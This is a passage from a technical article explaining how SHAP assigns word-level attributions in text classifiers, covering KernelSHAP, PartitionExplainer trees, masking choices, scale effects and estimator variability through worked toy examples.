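Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions, including one they call consistency. If the classifier changes so that "good" adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other words, consistency requires that the value of "good" not fall.

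These conditions are rules for sharing out a total, and none of them requires a word's value to match its effect in the sentence as written. Efficiency applies only to the full text, so the values of the words in a phrase need not add up to the classifier's score for that phrase. The values of "not" and "good" add up to −3.5, but the classifier gives "not good" −6.

### KernelSHAP's sampling

Computing exact Shapley values requires the classifier's output for every combination of words. Three words have 8 combinations, and 20 words have more than a million. The first film review in SHAP's sentiment notebook has nearly 130 tokens, which give more than 10³⁸ combinations.

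KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, runs the classifier on a sample of the combinations. It then looks for one number per word such that adding up the numbers of the words present comes as close as possible to the classifier's outputs. This is a linear regression in which a combination with s of the M words present has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of combinations with s words. The fit has to be exact for the full text and for the fully masked one. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression gives the Shapley values if it includes every combination. In the "not very good" game, the other six combinations all have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is indeed −4.5, 1.5 and 1.0.

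In longer texts, KernelSHAP gives the most weight to combinations in which nearly all or nearly none of the words are present. With 20 words, a combination with one word present has almost 50,000 times the weight of a combination with ten. If KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the combinations, its values are estimates and can differ from one run to the next.

### Splitting a tree of neighbouring tokens

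For text, the library defaults to a different method, PartitionExplainer. It arranges the tokens in a tree by joining neighbouring tokens into small groups and neighbouring groups into larger ones, until one group covers the whole text. It then works down from the top, splitting each group in two.

Suppose that the tree divides a text into a left and a right half. PartitionExplainer runs the classifier on each half alone. It values the left half at the average of what it adds when the right half is absent and what it adds when the right half is present. To divide that value within the left half, it repeats the procedure there, once with the right half absent and once with it present. A token i in the left half therefore gets

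value(i) = ½ × value(i, right half absent) + ½ × value(i, right half present)

and each of the two terms has the same form one level further down. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, wrote out this recursion for their work on images because they could not find it in published work.

When SHAP scores a token in the left half of the text, it always keeps or masks the right half as a whole, which greatly reduces the computation. Each split takes two runs of the classifier and leaves four smaller tasks, because each half must then be split once with the other half present and once with it masked. If every split divides a group evenly, a text of M tokens needs ⅔ × (M² − 1) runs, plus two for the full and the fully masked text. A 16-token text therefore needs 172 runs, compared with 65,536 to test every combination of present and masked tokens.

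A drawback of PartitionExplainer is that it skips most combinations of tokens in longer texts. With four tokens in two pairs, it runs the classifier on 12 of the 16 combinations and leaves out the four that have one token from each pair. It therefore never tests the first and third tokens without at least one of the others, even if the classifier responds to those two together.

SHAP's documentation gives the running time as quadratic for a balanced tree. If every split removed only one token from the end, however, the explainer would have to run the model on all 2^M combinations of the M tokens, as it would for exact Shapley values.

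The choice of tree also affects the values. A three-word text such as "not very good" has two possible trees of neighbouring words, one that groups "very good" and one that groups "not very". Each tree excludes the orders in which the third word comes between the two grouped words, which leaves four of the six orders.

| Method | not | very | good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −4.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −2 |
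| Tree that groups "very good" | −4.0 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −2 |
| Tree that groups "not very" | −4.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Leave-one-out | −7 | 4 | −1 | −4 |

When "very good" is the group, the value of "good" is the plain average of its four changes: 4 alone, 5 after "very", −5 after "not" and −1 after both. When "not very" is the group, "good" is added either to both of the other words or to neither, so its value is the average of 4 and −1. The value of "good" is twice as large in the second row, although the classifier is the same.

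More computation does not remove this difference. In the three-word game, PartitionExplainer has already run all eight combinations, and "good" still gets 0.75 or 1.5 instead of 1.0. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an older documentation page, says that the library's exact and partition methods agree with an unlimited budget, which is true if both use the same tree.

The tree breaks the symmetry condition. Suppose a review contains "superb", "brilliant" and "excellent", and any one of them raises the log-odds by 3, while further ones add nothing. Each word then has a Shapley value of 1. If the tree groups "brilliant" with "excellent", "superb" gets 1.5 and the other two get 0.75 each, although the classifier treats all three alike.

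*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the values from such a tree as keeping efficiency and additivity but replacing symmetry and the null-player condition with versions for groups. This is right for symmetry, but the null-player condition also holds for single words, because a word that never changes the output adds nothing in any order. It can fail only when the explainer stops before splitting the word's group.

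On tabular data, the tree often makes little difference. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, compared tree-based and exact Shapley values for a model that predicts Californian house prices from eight features, and found them close for most examples. *Simple California Demo 2.0*, a SHAP notebook on the same data, offers an explanation: the method measures each feature's effect with all the others masked and with all the others present, and these two results are bounds on its value.

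A word's effects with the other words absent and with them present do not always bound its effect in other contexts. "Good" adds 4 when the other words are absent and −1 when they are present, but it adds 5 after "very" and −5 after "not". Words often change each other's effects in this way, so the result for house prices is weak evidence about text.

### Owen values or Winter values

SHAP's documentation calls PartitionExplainer's results Owen values. Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value in 1977 to players who belong to groups, and Eyal Winter extended it in 1989 to groups within groups. Fulop argues that this name is wrong because a tree has many layers of groups, which makes the results a special case of Winter values.

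Fulop also wrote code for a more general version. SHAP's developers discussed whether it should work down the tree step by step or directly list the groups inside and outside a word's own group. The code was added to the library in version 0.48.0, whose release notes list Winter values and a new CoalitionExplainer as additions. This explainer accepts groups with more than two parts, but the computation required doubles with each further part. The California notebook now uses both names and states that some people call recursive Owen values Winter values.

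Rashid and colleagues keep Owen's name and point out that Owen's paper briefly sketches the case with several layers. The dispute does not affect the numbers, so "Owen values" and "Winter values" reported from PartitionExplainer are the same thing. For "not very good", the tree has only one layer of groups, so the results are also Owen values in the strict sense.

### How a phrase gets a number

A SHAP plot of a long review shows many phrases and few single words, mainly because SHAP limits how many times it runs the classifier on each text. The default limit, set in the explainer's source file *_partition.py*, is 500 runs. With a balanced tree, that is enough to split a text of about 27 tokens into single tokens, but the notebook's first review would need about 11,000 runs.

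PartitionExplainer therefore has to choose which group to split next, and it always picks the one whose presence changes the output most, after allowing for the weight of that comparison in the average. When the budget runs out, the library divides the credit of each unsplit group equally among its tokens.

The tree that groups "very good" shows what can happen on the way.

| Runs of the classifier | not | very | good |
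|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 (complete) | −4.0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

After four runs, the explainer has the outputs for the full text, the fully masked text, "not" and "very good". It assigns "very good" a value of 2.0, the average of its effect without "not" (5) and with it (−1), and gives each word half, or 1.0. It then splits the phrase without "not" first, because 5 is a larger change than −1, and the value of "good" rises to 2.0. Only the last two runs test the two words separately with "not" present, which lowers the value of "good" to 0.75.

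A SHAP value computed with a limited number of model evaluations can be wrong as well as coarse. The rule for choosing groups uses each group's total effect, which can be small even when the words in it have large opposing effects. Next to "not", the phrase "very good" changes the output by only −1, but "very" adds as much as 4 and "good" subtracts as much as 5.

SHAP's documentation for the text plot includes a film review in which an unsplit passage of 157 tokens gets a SHAP value of −0.086. The passage may be neutral, or it may contain praise and criticism that cancel out. A user can't tell which from the plot and would have to raise the limit on model runs to find out.

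The plot also automatically merges small groups of tokens when their joint effect differs strongly from the sum of their separate effects. A phrase on the plot may therefore be one that the explainer never split, or one that the plot merged again after the explainer split it. In either case, the plot prints the phrase's total and its number of tokens. For example, "−0.2 / 4" next to "underfunded," means that three word pieces and a comma total −0.2, or −0.05 each.

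Adding up the values of word pieces is harmless, since few readers care which piece of "underfunded" contributed more. Dividing a longer phrase's value equally among its tokens causes problems when someone collects single-token values over many texts, as the library's bar charts do. In another review from the text-plot documentation, an unsplit passage of 82 tokens gets a total of 1.306, so each token counts as 0.016, whether it is "insightful" or "the".

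Another setting, fixed_context, reduces the number of model runs by testing each group in only one context, with the rest of the text either absent or present. SHAP leaves any effect that the parts don't account for with the larger group and splits it equally among that group's tokens. With the tree that groups "very good", the value of "good" would be 2.5 if the rest were absent and −1 if it were present, compared with 0.75 for the default, which uses both contexts. The developers have disabled a line in the source file that would choose the faster setting for text, with a comment about erring on the side of speed. Anyone comparing SHAP values from different versions of the library should check this setting.

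### Explaining the probability or the log-odds

The payoff can be a label's probability or its log-odds, and the choice can change which words seem to matter most. If the base value in the "not very good" game is a log-odds of 0, the base probability is 0.5 and the probability for the full text is 0.12. The Shapley values for the probability are then −0.57 for "not", 0.04 for "very" and 0.15 for "good".

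When the output is measured as a probability, "good" has more than three times the value of "very", while on log-odds "very" has the larger value. Most of the value of "very" on log-odds comes from turning "not good" into "not very good", which raises the log-odds from −6 to −2 but the probability only from 0.002 to 0.12.

SHAP's sentiment notebook explains two film reviews on both the probability and log-odds scales. For the first, the complaint about cheap cardboard sets, the probability rises from a base value of 0.437 to 0.924, and the log-odds rise from −0.25 to 2.50. The table gives some of the SHAP values. Where the probability plot divides a phrase into smaller groups, the table gives the sum of their values.

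| Text | Value on probability | Value on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| *First review* | | |
| "good" (near the end) | 0.268 | 1.422 |
| "it is to good" | 0.102 | 1.448 |
| "as Babylon 5 is" | 0.068 | 1.206 |
| "who" | −0.049 | −0.343 |
| "characters cannot be overcome with" | −0.019 | −0.661 |
| "think" | 0.006 | −0.090 |
| "is" (before the last "good") | −0.028 | 0.078 |
| *Second review* | | |
| "Worth" | 0.164 | 1.247 |
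| "but" (the first one) | −0.114 | −1.739 |
| "nothing" | −0.111 | −1.313 |

The "good" near the end of the first review has more than four times the value of any other item on the probability scale, but on the log-odds scale it comes second to "it is to good", a fragment of the reviewer's comparison between the series and good science fiction. The most negative item changes from "who" to "characters cannot be overcome with". In the second review, "but" has the third-largest effect on probability and the largest on log-odds. "Think" and "is" change sign, though their values are small on both scales.

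The two plots also group words differently. The log-odds plot joins "it is" and "to good", which are separate items on the probability plot. It also splits "painfully one-dimensional", a single item on the probability plot, into "painfully one" and "-dimensional". This is expected because the explainer uses its budget where the output changes most, and the largest changes in probability are often not the largest in log-odds. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the limited budget rather than the scale.

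SHAP values add up to the output on both the probability and log-odds scales, although the notebook's stated reason for preferring log-odds is that probabilities are not additive and the conversion makes the values add up. On the first probability plot, the positive values sum to 0.947 and the negative ones to −0.461. Adding the base value gives 0.923, which matches the output of 0.924 apart from rounding.

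Comparing SHAP values between texts is safer on log-odds than on probability, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is already near 0 or 1. If a classifier added a fixed amount of log-odds for each word, SHAP would return those amounts in every text when computed on log-odds. When computed on probability, a word's value would vary with the rest of the text.

The probability scale suits a user who acts on the probability, such as the operator of a filter that blocks messages when the probability exceeds 0.9. No fixed rule converts values from one scale to the other. Adding the 1.422 for "good" to the first review's base value would raise the probability by 0.33, while subtracting it from the final output would lower the probability by 0.18. The plot's figure, 0.268, lies between the two. A published SHAP plot for a classifier is hard to interpret unless its caption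 names the scale.

### Groups that follow the grammar

Since the tree affects the values, it should ideally join words that belong together. Fragments such as "it is to good" suggest that the library's default tree for text often does not.

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) takes the groups from a parser, a program that divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into smaller phrases. It treats each phrase at a given level as a single player and runs a version of KernelSHAP on these players. It repeats this at every level, from single words up to whole sentences. For "not very good", if the players at one level were "not" and "very good", their values would be −4 and 2.

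A simpler way to value a phrase is to add up the Shapley values of its words, but this can give a different result. The values of "very" and "good" add up to 2.5, because "not" comes between them in some of the six orders. Mosca and colleagues compared their method with this approach and with PartitionExplainer, using DistilBERT sentiment classifiers and 20 texts.

| Method | Average time per explanation (seconds) |
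|---|---|
| PartitionExplainer | 2 |
| GrammarSHAP | 183 |
| KernelSHAP, word values added up | 3,554 |

The running times do not isolate the effect of grouping, because the two methods also handled missing words differently. KernelSHAP replaced them with words from a set of other texts, while GrammarSHAP used BERT's mask token. Mosca and colleagues credit the switch to the mask token with making their method 60 times faster.

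They found PartitionExplainer too coarse to pick out the positive and negative parts of a sentence, and judged GrammarSHAP better at this. They based this judgment on reading a few examples and acknowledge that they have no quantitative test, so their comparison is evidence of plausibility only.

Rashid and colleagues tested a similar idea more thoroughly on images. They replaced SHAP's default tree, which cuts an image into rectangles, with one that joins neighbouring areas of similar colour. With the same number of runs, the new tree generally did better on tests relevant to faithfulness, which added or removed the highest-ranked areas and measured how the model's output changed. The result supports fitting the tree to the material, but it may not carry over to text, because objects in a photograph have visible edges, while nobody knows whether a BERT classifier's internal groupings follow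 grammatical phrases.

Grammar does not always determine the grouping either. In "not very good", a parser may well join "very" to "good", but "not very" can also be a unit meaning something like "hardly". The value of "good" under one grouping is twice its value under the other.

*BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) introduces TransSHAP, which adapts SHAP to BERT classifiers. SHAP plots at the time often listed the most important words by the size of their values, which lost the word order. TransSHAP shows the values in the order of the text, so a reader can see "not" next to the word it modifies. Human evaluators rated its displays as competitive with those of other leading tools, but these ratings measure how well people liked the explanations.

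## What it means for a word to be absent

SHAP computes its averages from the classifier's outputs on texts with some of the words missing. Text has no natural way to represent a missing word, so the software has to fill each gap with something or close it. The classifier then processes the result like any other text.

SHAP's sentiment notebook removes "like this" from "I like this movie." in two ways.

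| Text given to the classifier | Log-odds for "positive" | Probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like this movie. | 5.16 | 0.994 | – |
| I [MASK] [MASK] movie. | 0.60 | 0.646 | 4.56 |
| I ... movie. | 4.22 | 0.985 | 0.94 |

With mask tokens as the replacement, "like this" contributes 4.56, or nearly nine tenths of the sentence's log-odds, but with three dots it contributes 0.94, less than a fifth. Each number comes from a single comparison, but SHAP values are averages of such comparisons, so they depend on the replacement too.

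Like the mask tokens, the three dots don't leave a true blank. BERT's tokenizer splits them into three full stops, so the classifier receives an oddly punctuated fragment about a movie and still labels it "positive" with high confidence. The two versions also differ in length, because the notebook uses one mask token for each missing word but a single set of dots for both missing words. We therefore can't tell from the example whether the choice of symbol or the number of symbols made the difference.

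### One replacement and no average

In Lundberg and Lee's theory, the payoff of a group of words is an expectation, the classifier's average output when those words stay fixed and the rest of the text varies. The SHAP library's Text masker, however, produces only one altered text for each combination of words, so there is "no expectation averaging", as SHAP's documentation puts it.

By default, the masker replaces each missing word with the tokenizer's mask token, or with three dots if the tokenizer has none. BERT's tokenizer has a mask token but GPT-2's does not, so a user who compares SHAP values for a BERT classifier and a GPT-2 classifier on default settings is comparing two maskers as well as two models. The collapse_mask_token setting replaces a run of missing words with one mask.

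The base value also depends on the masker. With the default masker for BERT, the base value is the classifier's output on a row of mask tokens as long as the text. The notebook's first film review has a base value of −0.25 in log-odds, and the second has −0.16. The base values differ because the two rows of masks differ in length, which is the only difference between them.

Both base values are close to 0, as most readers would expect of a text without words, but this need not be true for other classifiers or maskers. SHAP values add up to the output minus the base value, so those for the first review total 2.50 − (−0.25) = 2.75. If another masker gave a base value of 3, they would total −0.50, and the plot would show the words counting, on balance, against "positive" in a review that the classifier labels "positive". A positive value means that a word raised the output relative to a row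 of masks, not relative to an average review or the threshold between the two labels.

### The question behind each replacement

Researchers have tried many ways of making a word absent, and each one changes what the explanation measures. The table shows what happens to "like" in the same sentence under each method.

| Method | What the classifier receives | Question it comes closest to answering |
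|---|---|---|
| Mask token or unknown-word token | I [MASK] this movie. | What if there were a word here, but the classifier did not know which? |
| Deletion | I this movie. | What if the writer had left the word out? |
| Padding token | I [PAD] this movie. | What if this position were unused? |
| Zero vector | The sentence, with zeros as the word's starting vector | What if the word had no entry in the vocabulary table? |
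| Blocked attention | The full sentence, with no attention to "like" | What if no other position could draw on this one? |
| Word from another text | I the this movie. | What if an unrelated word stood here? |
| Word from a language model | I hate this movie. | What if another word that fits stood here? |

Deleting a word often leaves fluent text, as when "not" is removed from "not good", but it shifts all later words one place to the left, which changes their position vectors. Replacing the word with a padding token keeps the positions, but BERT normally receives padding only at the end of a text, where an attention mask excludes it.

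Parola, Jahromi and colleagues, in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, use both the zero vector and blocked attention. They block attention by setting the weights on the missing token to zero in every head and layer. The token's own vector still passes through the network, but its content can't reach [CLS].

Replacing an absent word with one from another text is closest to how SHAP handles tabular data, where it fills a gap with values from other rows. When Mosca and colleagues tried this with KernelSHAP on text, some of the replacements were [SEP] tokens from the ends of other texts. These changed the apparent length of the sentence, and [SEP] received a high attribution. This was one reason they switched to mask tokens.

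The last method in the table brings in a second model. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) masks the word, has BERT estimate how likely each vocabulary word is in the gap, and averages the classifier's output over the likely ones:

output without word i = Σ P(candidate | other words) × output with the candidate in place, summed over candidates

Suppose BERT gives "love" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.3 and "hate" 0.2, and the classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.99 with "love" or "like" and 0.02 with "hate". The weighted average is 0.80, so "like" gets credit for 0.19, the difference between the full sentence's 0.99 and that average. If BERT instead gave "hate" a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, the average would be 0.41 and the credit for "like" would be 0.58. The credit therefore depends on how much probability BERT gives to positive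 words, even when the classifier stays the same.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five of these methods in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on SST-2 and on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy, assuming that accuracy falls further the less the altered text resembles the training data.

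Mask tokens and blocked attention did best. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and dataset. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. The language-model method was regularly more than 10 points below the best.

That last result looks odd, since a language model produces the most natural text of the five methods, but natural text can have a new meaning. If the method turns "I like this movie." into "I hate this movie.", a good classifier should change its label, and the test counts that change as an error. Neither mask tokens nor zero vectors add new content, so the comparison is a fair reason to prefer mask tokens to zero vectors, but it is a weaker argument against language-model replacements.

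### Texts the classifier never saw in training

Even the best of these methods gives the classifier inputs unlike its training data. A sentiment classifier is fine-tuned on complete reviews, but SHAP runs it on reviews with half the words masked, single words among a hundred masks, and inputs made up only of masks.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found that models can behave badly on fragments of text. They repeatedly deleted the least important word from a text for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage with a confidence of 0.78. When they cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

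On average, the search cut questions to 2.3 words and SNLI sentences to 1.5. People could no longer do the tasks. Their score on the question-answering dataset fell from 81 to 32, although the model's answers did not change.

Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest fragments they could find, so a typical fragment in a SHAP calculation is less extreme. Their models also predate BERT. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat a high probability on a fragment as a sign that the fragment contains good evidence.

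Feng et al. (2018) did not blame the explanation method in every case. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model kept its answer and confidence when "Broncos" was removed, although the passage named two teams. Leave-one-out would correctly give "Broncos" little importance, because the model did neglect the word.

Hase and colleagues argue that, for a given classifier, there is no doubt that replacing the words caused the change in output. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. If the data contained no masks, the output on masked text depends heavily on accidents of training, such as the random starting parameters.

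They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, one mask token, so a word's importance is the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask token. If "decent" has log-odds of 1 and the mask token has −1, the importance of "decent" is 2. If another training run gives the mask token 2, the importance of "decent" is −1, although the two models may agree on every word in the dictionary.

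Masking words is less of a problem for BERT than for most networks because BERT's pretraining included mask tokens. But pretraining masked only about 12% of the tokens in a text, while SHAP can mask any number of them, including all. Fine-tuning may also overwrite what the network learned about the mask token.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, tested RoBERTa on texts with every token masked. Only the length of the text remains, so a model should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, which means they predicted less common labels for some of the masked texts. This matters for SHAP because its base value comes from a fully masked text.

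A statistical comparison of the vectors inside the network gave more mixed results. On BoolQ, a small dataset of yes-or-no questions, it classed masked texts as familiar even after ordinary fine-tuning. Madsen and his co-authors suspect that the training set was too small to make the model forget the mask token.

Some researchers still treat the token as neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses it for large language models on the grounds that it removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". The RoBERTa results are a reason to check this claim for each model. A classifier can behave differently on altered texts than on real ones, so a developer could build a model that misleads explainers that rely on altered texts.

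### Making masked text familiar

The most direct remedy is to include masked texts in the training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

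Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use a wider range. They leave half of each training batch unmasked, and for each text in the other half they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens. This covers every amount of masking that SHAP might use. They found no loss of ordinary performance on 16 datasets. However, training took up to about twice as many passes over the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial reasoning tasks.

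In their tests, explanation methods that mask words were consistently the most faithful. They did not test models with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid for those models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They did not include SHAP in the comparison.

Masked training also produces a new classifier, and the SHAP values describe that classifier rather than an existing filter whose decisions an auditor wants to understand. The new classifier has learned to guess a review's label from a twentieth of its words, which might make it rely more on single strong words. Hase and colleagues add that the training can't remove all influence of the random starting parameters. Still, masked training looks like the better choice for someone who is about to fine-tune a classifier and knows it will need SHAP explanations, since the drawbacks are small in that case.

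Madsen and colleagues moved the idea into pretraining with their 2026 language model, Steerling-8B. Its training masks anywhere from none to all of a text and has the model restore the missing tokens, so the mask token comes to mean "no information at this position". They argue that fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees because it has to reshape an existing network.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the classifier as it is and correct its outputs. In their opening example, a model finds a tumour in a brain scan, but labels the scan "healthy" when they black out irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. They call such a systematic lean "missingness bias" and measure it by comparing how often each label occurs with and without masking. If a classifier labels 50% of full texts "positive" but only 20% of masked ones,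 the bias is

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.19

and it would be 0 if the shares were the same. The measure can miss errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of texts changing label in each direction.

Their correction replaces the class scores z for a masked input with Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the label for the masked input matches the label for the full input as often as possible, preferably fitting them separately for each share of masked words. A classifier with two labels needs only six numbers per fit. On the brain scans, the correction improved SHAP's rankings in a test of whether the top-ranked areas were enough to support the prediction.

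The method takes little compute and needs only the model's scores. But it applies the same correction to any two masked texts with the same scores, so it removes a general bias but doesn't fix errors on particular texts. It also shifts the output towards the original label even when the masked words were the reason for that label. Sridhar and colleagues' language tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and medical exam questions, so it remains unclear how well the correction works for BERT classifiers.

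### Breaking or keeping the links between words

If the replacements for absent words are drawn from real texts, the analyst has to decide whether they should fit the words that remain. Suppose half the reviews in a dataset end with "highly recommended" and the other half with "utterly forgettable". A classifier uses only the last word, and gives log-odds of 2 for "recommended" and −2 for "forgettable". The table gives explanations of its output for a review that ends with "highly recommended".

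| | Absent words drawn regardless of context | Absent words drawn to fit the context |
|---|---|---|
| Average output with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| With "highly" only | 0 | 2 |
| With "recommended" only | 2 | 2 |
| With both words | 2 | 2 |
| **SHAP value of "highly"** | **0** | **1** |
| **SHAP value of "recommended"** | **2** | **1** |

In the right-hand column, "highly" gets half the credit although the classifier never uses it. Whenever "highly" is present, the only ending that fits is "recommended", so the software restores that word, which the classifier does use.

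Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the left-hand column in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using an equivalent example with two numbers. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. An experimenter finds the effect of a cause by setting it by hand, which breaks its usual links with everything else. They conclude that the absent inputs should come from their ordinary distribution, whatever values the present ones have.

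Lundberg and Lee proposed the version that keeps the links between features, and used the version that ignores them only because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the version used as an approximation is the correct one, and that trying to improve SHAP by filling gaps from context makes it worse. The null-player condition does not prevent this, because "highly" does change the payoff when the software fills gaps from context.

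(The left-hand version is often called "interventional". As *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out, that name refers only to interventions on the model's inputs. Its own "causal" Shapley values also take account of how the inputs affect one another in the world.)

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend drawing words to fit their context, as in the right-hand column. Drawing them regardless of context produces endings such as "highly forgettable", which never occur in the data, and a neural network's output on them could be almost anything. The objection to masks as unfamiliar inputs therefore also applies to these combinations of real words.

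Frye and colleagues used artificial data to show that ignoring the links between numbers in a record can make explanations wrong. Each record had 20 numbers that were all noisy readings of the same hidden value, except that in outliers the first five readings came from the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation had to rank those five numbers highest. Explanations that ignored the links were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because they relied on mixing numbers from different records, which itself created outliers. Explanations that kept the links had far fewer errors.

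Suppose a second classifier for the invented reviews looks only at "highly" or "utterly". It agrees with the first on every real review. If we ignore context when filling the gaps, "highly" gets a value of 2 and "recommended" gets 0, the reverse of their values for the first classifier. If we use context, each word gets 1 for both classifiers. Frye and colleagues consider it a strength that models with identical behaviour on real data get identical explanations. Janzing and colleagues would say that such an explanation fails to show which input the model uses.

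Both positions are sound, but they suit different questions. A reader who wants to know which words carry information about the label can keep the links. Frye and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts drug use from ten yes-or-no answers. They trained a separate model on every subset of the answers, and the average gain in accuracy from adding an answer matched the values that kept the links. Explaining how a particular classifier reaches its label requires breaking the links, even though this produces some strange texts.

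SHAP's mask token may not fully break the links in BERT, even though it brings in no other word, because BERT was pretrained to predict masked words. Given "highly [MASK]", a fine-tuned classifier might still represent something like "recommended" at the masked position and use it in its score. SHAP would then give "highly" credit on masked texts for an effect it does not have on real ones.

### Different values from the same method

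KernelSHAP's random sampling is another source of variation. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much its results change between runs. They explained the predictions of fine-tuned BERT classifiers on 500 Yelp restaurant reviews and 500 MNLI texts, replacing absent words with the padding token, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

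| Samples per text | Rank correlation between runs, Yelp | Words shared by two top-five lists, Yelp | Seconds per text, Yelp | Rank correlation between runs, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 |

Published work typically uses sample sizes of 25, 200 or 2,000. With 200 samples, two runs on the same review with the same classifier shared about one of their five most important words. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and were already much less stable at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues think this is because single words and short phrases can have large effects on a label, and a small sample may miss the combinations that reveal them.

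A different estimator, which adds the words one at a time in 25 random orders, reached a correlation of 0.84 on Yelp but took 184 seconds per text. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a second BERT model to predict the estimator's values directly. Their model takes less than a twentieth of a second and always returns the same values for the same text. This repeatability is convenient, but it means that rerunning the model does not reveal the remaining prediction error.

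As the number of samples grows, SHAP's estimates converge on the exact Shapley values for whichever replacement the user chose. Another replacement has different exact values, so taking more samples doesn't help the user choose a masker.

PartitionExplainer does not sample at random. SHAP's notebook explains the same two reviews three times on the log-odds scale, setting up the masker differently each time, and prints identical values. Getting the same plot twice therefore doesn't show how the tree or the limit on model runs affects the values.

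One way to reduce the noise is to use larger units of text. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran SHAP ten times on each text, replacing whatever was absent with an unknown-word token, and compared the top-ranked quarter of the tokens between runs. They then did the same with whole sentences as the units. They measured overlap as the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. For BERT on IMDB reviews, the median overlap was 62 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. On Wikipedia articles, the gain was only 12 points. The gain also depended on masking whole sentences. When they added up token values instead, the sentence totals often varied more than the token values did.

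Zafar and colleagues also compared two BERT classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters. On IMDB, the two classifiers had the same top quarter of tokens for none of the reviews, but the same top quarter of sentences for 53%. Exact agreement is much easier with sentences, since the top quarter of a ten-sentence review is only two or three sentences. On Wikipedia articles, the two classifiers agreed less on sentences than on tokens. Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences between the classifiers, because two classifiers with similar accuracy can rely on different words.

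## What one number per word leaves out

A list of word scores can't express everything the classifier did, even if the user has settled on a masker and the software has tested every combination of words. In the invented "not very good" game, "good" on its own raises the log-odds by 4 and "not" lowers them by 1. If these effects added up, "not good" would raise them by 3, but it lowers them by 6. The difference of −9 is the interaction between the two words.

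For larger groups, the interaction is what remains after subtracting every smaller effect inside the group:

interaction(S) = v(S) − Σ interaction(T), summed over every smaller group T within S

For a single word, the interaction is the word's separate effect. The single words and pairs in "not very good" add up to −5, but the full text scores −2, so the three words together have an interaction of +3. This reflects how "very" softens "not good".

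The Shapley formula divides each interaction equally among the words that take part in it.

| Group | Interaction | Share of "not" | Share of "very" | Share of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 | – | – |
| very | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| good | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| not, very | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| not, good | −9 | −4.5 | – | −4.5 |
| very, good | 1 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not, very, good | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
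| **Total** | **−2** | **−4.5** | **1.5** | **1.0** |

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) shows that SHAP values always divide up a model's separate effects and interactions, which together are called its functional ANOVA decomposition.

Negation is a relation between "not" and "good", but SHAP splits its effect equally between them, adding −4.5 to each word's score. A SHAP plot shows only the total of 1.0 for "good", which combines 4 for its positive meaning, −4.5 for half the negation and 1.5 from groups of words that include "very".

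### Different classifiers with the same scores

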